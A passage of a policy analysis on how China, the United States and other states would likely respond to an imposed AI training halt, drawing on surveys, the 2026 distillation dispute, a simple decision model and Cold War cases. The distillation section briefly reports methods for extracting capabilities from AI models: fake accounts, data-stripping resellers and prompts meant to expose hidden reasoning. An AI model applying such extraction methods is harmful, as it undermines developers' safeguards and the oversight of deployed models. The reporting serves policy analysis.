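Iranian officials conceded nothing. The Iran Primer (2018) collected their reactions, which are hard to reconcile. Hamid Baeidinejad, the ambassador in London, wrote on 1 May that the agency had already known about all the documents Netanyahu presented. The next day he told CNN that nobody had ever shown Iran any proof. He also claimed that the agency's 2015 assessment had cleared Iran of having a weapons programme. Others focused on the timing, since President Trump was about to decide whether to leave the 2015 agreement.

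People elsewhere mostly found support for what they already thought. Trump said the archive showed he had been "100 percent right", according to The Iran Primer's *US Response to Israeli Claims on Iran* (2018), and he left the agreement eight days later. European governments, which wanted to keep the agreement, reacted coolly, as Truthdig's *Europe Cool to Netanyahu's Contentions on Iran* reported. Stewart and Scott (2018), in *The atomic archives and the future of the JCPOA*, thought the presentation itself revealed nothing new about Iran's past. The agency repeated its conclusions from 2015.

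Arnold and colleagues revised the technical history, but they disagreed among themselves about the 2015 agreement and didn't think the facts settled what anyone should do next. They also advised against putting the whole archive online because it contained detailed weapon designs. Those designs were still a good reason to keep part of the evidence secret thirteen years after the first documents reached the agency.

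### After the strikes of June 2025

The archive had more effect as a source of places to inspect. In 2019 inspectors reportedly visited a second warehouse that Netanyahu had identified, although Iran had already removed most of its contents. Traces of uranium there and at other old sites led to a new dispute, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations.

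Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which Iranian officials accused of preparing the way for the attack. Britain, France and Germany then started the procedure for restoring the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 agreement, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran and the agency had just agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over in November, after the board passed another critical resolution.

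In 2008 Iran complained that it couldn't see the evidence against it. By 2025 it mainly feared that whatever it showed inspectors would help its enemies choose targets, and its accusers could not have removed that fear however open they were. A country that expected an attack on its data centres would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, even if it had seen all the evidence for a halt.

The documents' effect on public opinion in Iran is harder to determine. The Mail & Guardian reported that American and European officials worried in August 2009 that Iranians might rally round their leaders, but they feared the effect of harsher economic sanctions after a disputed election. The CISSM poll in autumn 2025 found signs of a rally, but Iran had just been bombed. The rally probably had very little to do with whether people believed that some papers from 2002 were forged.

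## How China and the United States would be likely to receive a halt

China and the United States have the most capable AI models, so a halt that mattered would have to bind at least one of them. Under the draft agreement of November 2025, each could veto most measures against its own developers, so a halt that either opposed would probably have to be imposed outside such an agreement, most likely by the other country. China has faced American restrictions on its technology for years, and there is much evidence about how its people and officials react. The United States usually imposes such restrictions and rarely faces them, so predicting how Americans would react involves more guesswork.

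### What American tariffs did to Chinese opinion

*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) describes three survey experiments on whether American trade barriers made Chinese people less willing to trade. About 3,000 people across China answered each survey online. Some first read a short reminder that the United States had raised barriers such as tariffs. Everyone then rated what China should do with its own barriers, from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

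| Survey | Average with no reminder | Fall with a reminder of US barriers | Wanted higher barriers, no reminder | Wanted higher barriers, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about 0.7 | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | about 4.3 | 0.7 | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 52% | 70% |

All three falls are very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop between the first two surveys is even larger. The first took place during a truce in the trade war, but in May 2019 Washington raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese exports from 10% to 25% and effectively barred American companies from dealing with the telecoms firm Huawei. By the summer, support for open trade was about two points lower even among people who had read no reminder. The two groups of respondents may have differed in ways nobody measured, but age, income and similar traits did not explain the drop. A one-sentence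 reminder therefore probably understates the effect of a newly announced halt.

In Frye's surveys, a similar reminder barely changed Russians' support for their leaders. The two results are compatible because Steinberg and Tan asked about policy and Frye asked about politicians. A halt could easily make Chinese people less willing to cooperate with foreigners without making them fonder of their own government. Yue found roughly this pattern during the same trade war.

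The first two surveys also included an experiment on American technology restrictions, which are closer to a halt than tariffs are. People who read about restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely than others to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms, and Steinberg and Tan say the results closely match those for tariffs. A similar effect appeared in Argentina, where a survey of 1,216 people in December 2019 found that support for freer trade was 7.6 percentage points lower among those who had just read about new American tariffs on Argentine goods.

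The second survey gives little evidence that people mind a restriction less when it applies to many countries. People who read that the tariffs fell mainly on China gave an average answer of 3.50, and people who read that they fell on all of America's major trading partners gave 3.64, a difference that could be due to chance. International rules helped somewhat more. When the reminder added that countries raising their own tariffs would break the rules of the World Trade Organization, of which China is a member, the average was 0.4 points higher, though still lower than with no reminder at all. A treaty that China had already signed might soften the response to a halt in the same way, though a rule against retaliating is easier to accept than a rule that requires stopping work.

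The anger may also spread beyond the country that caused it. In 2021 respondents answered a separate question about China's trade with the United States, and the reminder lowered support for that trade by only 0.17 points. Steinberg and Tan estimate that the wish to retaliate against the United States explains about 9% of the overall fall, though the order of the questions may have made this figure too low. They suggest that people who feel mistreated by one country become less cooperative with every country. Another possible explanation is that support for trade with the United States was already low, at 2.6, and had little room to fall. But if Steinberg and Tan are right, a halt imposed by Washington could reduce support in China even for AI safety agreements that don't involve the United States.

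### Retaliation before talks

A more recent survey asked what people wanted their government to do. In *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report results from China Pulse, a project of Emory University and the Carter Center, an American nonprofit. They worked with a Chinese survey company to question 2,506 adults between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, using quotas to match the population's age, gender and region.

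If the United States started a trade war, 62% of respondents wanted China to retaliate even if this harmed China's own economy. When asked how China should respond to continued American limits on chip exports, 40% chose restricting exports of rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates and which are used in magnets and electronics. Another 35% chose investing more in China's chip industry, 21% chose getting round the limits through third countries, and 4% chose negotiating with the United States.

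More people in China may want talks than the small share in that last figure. The four answers add up to 100%, so each person apparently picked only one, and many who chose rare earths may have seen them as a way to get a better deal. In the same survey, 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement with low tariffs, and only 5% expected China to make great concessions. Zeller and colleagues think people were choosing what had already worked in 2025, when China restricted rare earths and the dispute ended in a truce.

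They also suggest that people preferred rare-earth limits to chip investment out of frustration with American policy, but a five-point gap is weak support for that. The public's apparent readiness to back retaliation in an unrelated area matters more for a halt, because it means China might respond to a limit on training by cutting the supply of magnets. The 21% who preferred to go through third countries show that many people consider evading a restriction respectable, at least when the restriction is foreign and concerns chips.

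### How far to trust the Chinese surveys

None of these surveys asked about a halt on AI training. A halt would probably be more offensive than a tariff or a chip restriction, because it would restrict what Chinese companies may do with equipment they already own, rather than make something more expensive or scarcer. Nobody has measured this difference.

In the China Pulse survey, 62% of respondents endorsed costly retaliation. That figure could be somewhat inflated, because endorsing retaliation is the safe answer when it is official policy. But fear alone would have produced a nearly unanimous result.

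The 2019 surveys are a better check. That summer the *People's Daily* was defending tariffs on American goods but still praising free trade, yet most respondents wanted higher barriers in general. Steinberg and Tan also found that people who followed the news more did not consistently react more strongly to the reminders. So respondents weren't simply repeating what they had read. But someone who feels free to be more nationalistic than the official newspaper may not feel free to be less so, and this check can't detect that caution.

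The online samples in the trade surveys were younger and better educated than the country as a whole. This may not matter much for judging the reaction to a halt, because younger, educated people online are probably the ones who would argue about it. The engineers and officials who would decide whether to obey are too few for any national survey to measure their views.

### What chip controls taught China

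The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has responded mainly by making its own. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced processor from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer also under American restrictions, and many people in China celebrated it as a defeat for the controls. In 2025 the US government let the American company Nvidia resume sales to China of a weakened AI chip, the H20, but the Chinese government was no longer eager to buy. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in the chip but published no technical proof of them, and Nvidia said there were none.

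The export controls therefore hurt China's AI developers but gave its chipmakers a protected market and strong political support. A training limit set in FLOP would not protect the chipmakers, because it would apply to Chinese and American chips alike, and they would lose orders for large training clusters. Export controls divide the industry a little because some firms gain from them, but a halt would give chipmakers and AI developers the same reason to object.

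Chinese officials may also have learned from the chip controls that holding out works. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. With the gap this small despite the controls, the Chinese government has little reason to think it couldn't get round the next restriction too.

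### Replies to the distillation charges

In 2026 the Chinese and US governments argued repeatedly about distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The dispute is a useful comparison because the United States published much more evidence as the year went on. If secrecy were the main reason for China's hostility, China's replies should have become less hostile, or at least more detailed.

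The American government first made the charge on 23 April, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and extract capabilities from American models. Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" this, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Anthropic had already publicly accused three Chinese companies. China's embassy called the White House's charge pure slander.

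In July, senior American officials reportedly wanted investigations and might impose sanctions on Chinese AI firms. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the threats lacked factual and legal grounds and called them "AI hegemony", according to People's Daily Online's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said Chinese companies had released models very soon after their American rivals, which presumably meant they had had little time to copy. It added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese ones.

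On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and roughly when. Moonshot, for example, had allegedly taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, starting in mid-2025. The agencies described fake accounts, resellers that removed identifying data, and prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

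China's reply to the advisory was no more detailed. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. On 9 September the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a normal practice that American firms also used, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry spoke of unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's statement did not discuss what any particular company had done, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

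Publishing the details did not force Beijing to explain them, because Beijing could dispute that the conduct was wrong without saying whether it had happened. A government could respond the same way to evidence for a halt. If the sender published proof that a Chinese laboratory had trained above the limit, Beijing could answer that training is normal, that Americans do it too, and that the limit is unfair.

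This comparison has limits. The advisory made specific allegations, but outsiders couldn't check them without the American companies' account records, so it fell well short of full disclosure. Official protests are also easy to issue and full of stock phrases, and they provide little evidence of what officials believe. A detailed advisory might have convinced some officials, or some third countries, even if no ministry's statement reflected it.

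In the advisory, the agencies suggested that American AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This could make a later halt harder to justify, because a Chinese institute trying to confirm a dangerous ability in an American model would now have reason to doubt that it was seeing the model's real behaviour.

### A slowdown argued in public

On 12 September, four days after the advisory, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon agreed.

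Amodei's argument was public, including the parts about China, and cited no secret evidence. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". He supported the existing controls on advanced chips, wanted stronger measures against distillation, and said democratic nations had to keep their lead. He said the United States and others should then try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

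The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. In the Global Times articles, it was mainly commentators who made the sharper charge that the slowdown was a plan to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that companies that struggle to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down while they keep running. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, but a forecaster should not treat a commentator's words as government policy.

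The evidence for this charge was public. The same essay contained both the request that China slow down and the request that it get fewer chips. Much of the other material was also public and American. The newspaper cited Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by selling shares, its huge contracts for computing power, and a remark by David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal "a regulatory capture". Beijing has little need to invent a hidden motive, because prominent Americans already allege one.

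Full disclosure would not have helped much here, because Beijing objected to something that was already public. Anyone announcing a halt who wanted China to accept it would do better to leave chip controls out of the announcement. That may not be possible, because American politicians who support the controls might refuse to back a halt without them.

### Two American measures in one week

In October the United States took two measures against Chinese AI companies, and the public could see more of the evidence for one than for the other. Comparing the two is the closest thing in this dispute to a test of how secrecy affects the reaction.

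On 19 October it emerged that the Department of Homeland Security had months earlier ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the order to 26 June, while *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) describes it as a July order. In a letter, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, gave general reasons: DeepSeek stores data in China, where the law gives the government wide power to obtain it, and users may reveal sensitive information in their prompts.

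The order followed a review by the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which advises on risky suppliers. The council considers both public and non-public information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Some of the evidence against DeepSeek may therefore be secret, though outsiders cannot tell how much was secret or how important it was.

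On the same day, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over stolen Google trade secrets. Much of the evidence of the theft was already public. At the American trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, prosecutors showed that he had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. One of the five entities was a company Ding had founded. The jury's verdict did not cover the other four, which China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists as an investment firm called MiraclePlus and its funds.

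The Ministry of Commerce condemned both measures in a single statement the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the spokesperson said the DeepSeek order relied on "so-called national security concerns" and the sanctions on the "so-called issue of 'theft of trade secrets'". The ministry was as dismissive of the trade secrets accusation, which had gone to a public trial, as it was of the national security concerns. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

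If anything, the statement gave more space to the DeepSeek order, but that may only be because DeepSeek is famous. Two measures are too few to settle the matter, and they differed in other ways. The order covered only American agencies' own use of DeepSeek, and there were no public signs that they had used it, while the sanctions stopped Americans from investing in the five entities. Still, the result is consistent with the distillation dispute. Chinese officials reject American charges whether or not they can see the proof, so secrecy would probably add little to their first public response to a halt.

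Chinese officials who privately wanted to comply with a halt would need evidence to show their colleagues, though their public statements would not reveal this. An unsupported assertion by American intelligence would not be enough, especially after the Yinhe incident of 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and an inspection found none.

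The DeepSeek order also shows that a restriction can stay out of public view for months. It became public months after it took effect, and China's ministries protested the next day. A halt could not be hidden from the developers who had to obey it, but a government that accepted one privately might avoid the row that follows an announcement.

### China's offers to talk

Even the angriest of these statements left room for negotiation. In July the Ministry of Commerce asked for more dialogue on AI. In September it said the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments and that China was willing to discuss AI on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. This was a tense time, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the distillation dispute came shortly before planned talks. In October the ministry condemned the DeepSeek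 order and, in the same statement, asked the United States to make good use of the AI dialogue.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

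This is still far from a halt. Neither government has said it would stop training, and a government can endorse "human control" without giving anything up. China's repeated calls for joint governance may also be partly for show, since they present China as the reasonable party to the many countries without frontier AI. But a government that wanted only to use AI disputes to stir up anger at home would have little reason to repeat the offer in every statement. Public denunciation combined with continued talks looks much more like the bargaining that most China Pulse respondents expected.

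The Chinese government complains that Americans are misusing AI safety, but it has not told its public that safety itself is a foreign trick. This makes a later change of policy easier. The government could accept a limit that came out of the dialogue and tell people that Washington had finally agreed to treat China as an equal. State media can probably shift opinion somewhat in either direction, as the experiments on the South China Sea suggest.

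Chinese officials might still see an equal limit as unfair because, as Ma objected, the leader stays in front if everyone stops at the same point. But the United States has more and better chips, and a cap on FLOP would stop it from using that advantage. The Stanford figures also suggest that the two countries' models are close, so China would lose less from a freeze now than it would have a few years ago. The Chinese government's view probably depends on whether officials expect to catch up.

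### The United States as the target

American officials object to foreign authority over AI in principle. In September 2025 Kratsios told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A government that rejects such control in general would hardly accept a binding order from an international body that withheld its evidence.

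The other objection is that China would win. After Amodei's essay, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI would lose the edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead. Both were responding to a proposal from an American company, and they would object more strongly to one from abroad. Americans who favour a slowdown also take the argument seriously. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

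The American public is much less enthusiastic about fast AI development than its leaders. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said development was too fast, and only 8% said it was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll in September, cited by Our World in Data, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in North America and Europe more nervous about AI and people in Asia more excited. It compares regions rather than the two countries, but it suggests that a halt would have more sympathisers among Americans than among Chinese people.

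Polls like these can mislead a forecaster. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI in general, not who should slow it down or on whose evidence. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want an American law to slow it and still be furious at a Chinese demand to do so. Like the Israelis in Grossman and colleagues' experiment, Americans may give way only to a close ally. If Beijing demanded a halt without proof, support would probably fall well below 64%.

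The poll does show that an American president would have a choice. Chinese leaders who accepted a halt would have to explain it to a public that seems to favour retaliation, but an American president could present it as something most voters already wanted, provided it didn't look like obedience to a rival. The opposition party could still accuse the president of surrendering to China, in terms like those Johnson has already used.

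Resistance from the industry is harder to predict. The heads of three leading American laboratories have called for slower progress, so they would find it awkward to say that there is no danger. But they have also committed enormous sums to growth. Global Times lists Anthropic's computing deals, including one with Amazon for more than $100 billion over ten years, and investors expect revenue from the next models to pay for such deals. An executive can support a slowdown that binds every rival on terms the industry helped to write, but still challenge in court a sudden halt based on undisclosed evidence. Smaller companies might object more loudly if they suspected the leaders of writing the rules.

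The American government would often have seen the evidence itself, because many dangerous findings would come from American laboratories or intelligence agencies. The American public would not have seen it, and people who remember the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003 have some reason to be sceptical. But selected members of Congress could see classified material and vouch for it. China would more often be asked to take an American finding on trust. Chinese laboratories are close enough to the frontier to look for the same ability in their own models, which might help, but a halt would probably come before they had finished.

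If the evidence came from Chinese intelligence about an American laboratory, the roles would be reversed. Washington could demand proof, the company could deny everything, and Beijing would have an informant to protect. A mild version of this happened in 2025, when a Chinese regulator cast suspicion on an Nvidia chip without technical proof and the company denied the allegation. Few Americans seem to have taken much notice, perhaps because the loss was limited to one company's sales in China and nobody told the United States to stop doing anything.

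### Where resistance is most likely

China would be most likely to refuse a halt if the United States imposed it alone, kept the evidence secret, and added new chip controls. The chip controls and the fact that the halt came from the United States would contribute more to a refusal than the secrecy would. Beijing used much the same terms to reject a published advisory, sanctions that followed a public trial, and a ban that may rest partly on secret information, so full disclosure alone should not make refusal much less likely. Retaliation would be popular with the Chinese public, and the government could use rare earths to retaliate, as it has done successfully before.

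China would be least likely to resist a limit that was negotiated in its AI dialogue with the United States, stopped Chinese and American companies on the same day, and did not cover chip exports. Chinese experts would need to see the evidence, mainly so that officials who favoured the agreement could defend it against those who did not. Even if the government accepted the limit, it might keep criticising American motives in public, so such criticism would not by itself indicate a refusal.

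In the United States, the backlash would be strongest against a foreign or international order that Americans believed China was evading. Such an order would raise both the objection to outside control and the fear of falling behind, and that fear would persuade people who were not troubled by outside control. A halt would meet least resistance if the evidence came from American sources, members of both parties had seen it, and inspectors could check that Chinese training had stopped too. The United States might well then resist less than China, because so many Americans already want AI to slow down. Without such inspections, the argument about losing to China would probably prevail in Washington regardless of public opinion.

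## Estimating whether training would continue in secret

An angry public can reward only the defiance it sees, so strong backlash would mostly push a government towards refusing a halt openly. That might make secret training less likely, because a government that has openly refused has much less to hide. Some governments defy openly and still conceal, though. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it still kept inspectors away from its suspected waste sites.

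Whether training continues in secret depends largely on the officials and engineers who would do the work. Money or fear will persuade some of them, but the work is much easier to justify for those who privately believe that foreigners invented the danger or that the rival is still training too. Withholding the evidence matters more here than in public arguments between governments, because officials who can't see it have to judge the halt by what they think of whoever imposed it. A minister might also call the halt a plot purely for effect, and engineers might believe it.

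### How far an order would change officials' minds

Suppose that officials in the target state think there is a 30% chance that AI has reached a dangerous ability. A rival then orders them to halt training and keeps its evidence secret. The officials can't judge the evidence, but they can ask how likely the rival would be to give this order if there were no danger. The numbers in this example are invented, only to show what the answer depends on.

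Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. The danger is real in 300 of them. The rival orders a halt in 90% of these, which makes 270 halts. In the other 700 there is no danger, but the rival orders a halt in 60% of them anyway, by mistake or to hold back a competitor, which makes another 420. Of the 690 halts, 270 follow a real danger, or 39%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

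p = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

The order has raised the officials' belief in the danger by only nine percentage points, because they can easily imagine the rival giving the same order for selfish reasons. Better intelligence would hardly help the rival. Even if the rival detected every real danger instead of 90% of them, the officials' belief would reach only 42%.

If the rival has to stop its own developers as well, a false alarm harms it much more. It might then order a halt in only 15% of the situations without danger, which would leave 105 groundless halts instead of 420 and raise belief to 72%. If the target state's experts can also check the evidence, the rival could expect them to expose a false alarm, and the 15% might fall to 5%. That would leave 35 groundless halts and raise belief to 89%.

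Evidence that experts could check might bring the rate close to 5% even without a reciprocal halt, so these figures don't show that reciprocity matters more than checkable evidence. The 15% may also be too low, because a rival that is ahead might be happy to freeze everyone where they are, as the Chinese analyst Ma Jihua said of the American slowdown proposal.

### Whether continuing is worth the risk

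Officials who are only 39% sure of the danger might still stop, if they have enough to lose. Call their belief in the danger p. Let G be what the state gains from further training if the danger is unreal, and L what it loses if the danger is real. Let q be the chance that others detect the secret training, and S the penalty if they do. A state that weighs these things coolly continues if

(1 − p)G > pL + qS

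The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected loss from the danger plus the expected penalty. If G and L are both 10, the penalty S is 5 and the chance of detection q is 30%, then the expected penalty qS is 1.5.

| Chance that the rival orders a halt without real danger | Belief in the danger, p | Expected gain, (1 − p)G | Expected cost, pL + qS | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
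| 60% (only the target halts, evidence secret) | 39% | 6.1 | 5.4 | Continue |
| 15% (the rival halts too) | 72% | 2.8 | 8.7 | Stop |
| 5% (the target can also check the evidence) | 89% | 1.1 | 10.4 | Stop |

Only the state that doubts the danger continues training, and it only slightly prefers continuing to stopping. A chance of detection above about 43% would deter it too. If its officials ignored the order completely and their estimate of the danger stayed at 30%, deterring it would take a chance of detection above 80%.

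The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If S were 2 instead of 5, even certain detection would not deter the state in the first row, because its expected gain of 6.1 would still exceed its expected cost of 5.9. A sender that can't publish its proof of secret training could easily end up with too small a penalty, because other countries may be unwilling to join in imposing it.

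A large enough prize could also change the other two choices. The state would continue if G were a little over three times L with belief at 72%, or about nine times L with belief at 89%. Some officials may well think leading the world in AI is worth that much.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a state avoids the danger by stopping. If officials think the rival is still training in secret, they may expect the disaster to happen whatever they do. In the 72% case, they would then weigh only the expected penalty of 1.5 against a gain of 2.8, so the state would continue even though it believed in the danger. Suspicion that the rival is cheating can therefore cancel most of the effect of good evidence.

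The formula also counts danger only as a reason to stop, but a military might see it as a reason to continue as well. An AI system that can break codes or help design weapons is dangerous but also useful to an army. Generals who learn that a foreign government wants training halted because of such an ability may conclude that the ability is within reach.

Secrecy reduces the gain from training, because a company can't openly sell a model it isn't supposed to have. Secret training is therefore worth more to armed forces and intelligence services than to ordinary businesses. The risk of detection also grows with time. A 10% chance each year comes to about 41% over five years, so a project that seems unlikely to be detected at the start may still be detected before it becomes useful.

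The formula omits open refusal, which may be the best choice for a government with an angry public and little fear of sanctions. It also treats the state as a single person. The head of a laboratory may gain a large budget from secret work while everyone else bears most of the risk, and may also be the person advising the president on whether the danger is real.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

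In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks soon afterwards. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the British provisions for on-site verification from the final text. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme. The expanded programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities.

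The Soviet Union secretly continued its programme on a very large scale, for reasons unrelated to backlash. It had helped to write the ban, which applied equally to the United States, and ordinary Soviet citizens knew nothing about the programme. In the invented example, a reciprocal halt was enough to make the target stop, but the Soviet programme grew even though the United States had stopped.

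One possible explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans had stopped, but the evidence for this is mixed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still working on offensive biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners might have believed it, but that the most senior intelligence officials would have known it was false.

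Openness did little to correct the usual Soviet claim that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the weapons work to universities and companies. Showing visitors an empty building could not disprove it. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons facility that the National Cancer Institute was taking over in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

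American agencies had also encouraged the suspicion. For some time after the November 1969 announcement, a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that the false messages did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 don't mention them either. But those documents date from about fifteen years after the decision, so the omission proves little, and the messages reached Moscow at about the time Soviet officials were preparing the decision. Leitenberg is probably right, since the programme had older and stronger causes, but the messages may still have had some effect.

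### Who wanted the Soviet programme

Zilinskas largely credits the expansion to two men who had their own reasons for wanting it. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a talented biochemist who advised the Politburo on science. Soviet genetics was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he seems to have realised that the leadership would pay for weapons sooner than for medicine. He reportedly said, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not certain the quotation is genuine. Several scientists said weapons did not interest him personally.

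The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme at a time when some officers considered it useless. He probably argued that the Americans had hidden their own programme rather than ended it. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped people like Smirnov. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left most military questions to the defence ministry.

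So people who worked in the programme may have sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, while the people at the top who could have corrected them had little reason to do so. If a rival ordered an AI training halt, the heads of military AI projects would be in much the same position as Smirnov. They would stand to lose their budgets, and they would probably be among the few people the leadership asked about the danger. With no evidence to examine, the leadership would find it hard to tell whether any doubts they expressed were sincere or self-interested.

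The Soviet military also had good reason to expect that nobody would find out. Zilinskas lists this high chance of secrecy among six factors behind the decision. In the example, this means q was low. Western governments got their first inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for well over a decade.

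Detection brought little penalty. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. His own military also habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but the officials who had run it kept their jobs, and three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014. A new leader who wants to obey a halt may find a secret project very hard to stop.

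### Iraq after the Osirak strike

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear research reactor that the French were building for Iraq near Baghdad. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses several new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack, which many people have praised for keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam Hussein's hands, had mixed effects. The attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it had not had before, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was extremely inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a nuclear weapon.

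In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter also doubts that the strike succeeded. He argues that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. He also finds, from accounts by four former Iraqi nuclear scientists, that Saddam devoted more resources to the programme after the strike and moved it underground. Fields made the same case more recently in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

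The strike probably increased G in the formula, because a nuclear weapon could deter the next attack. The strike also gave Iraq a strong reason to hide the work. Neither effect depended on what Saddam thought of Israel's evidence, so publishing that evidence would hardly have changed his decision.

This history relies partly on people who worked in the programme, who may prefer to say that it began as a response to an attack. Iraq was also at war with Iran at the time and might have wanted nuclear weapons anyway. Still, this history is a reason to worry about the enforcement provisions in the November 2025 draft agreement, which would let members destroy another state's chips. International Security's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can push a weapons programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Satellite pictures would clearly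 show a destroyed data centre but might not show the smaller ones that replaced it.

### States that never started

The Soviet Union and Iraq are poor guides to how often states cheat, because they are well known for cheating. A government that considered a forbidden weapon and decided against it leaves historians much less to study.

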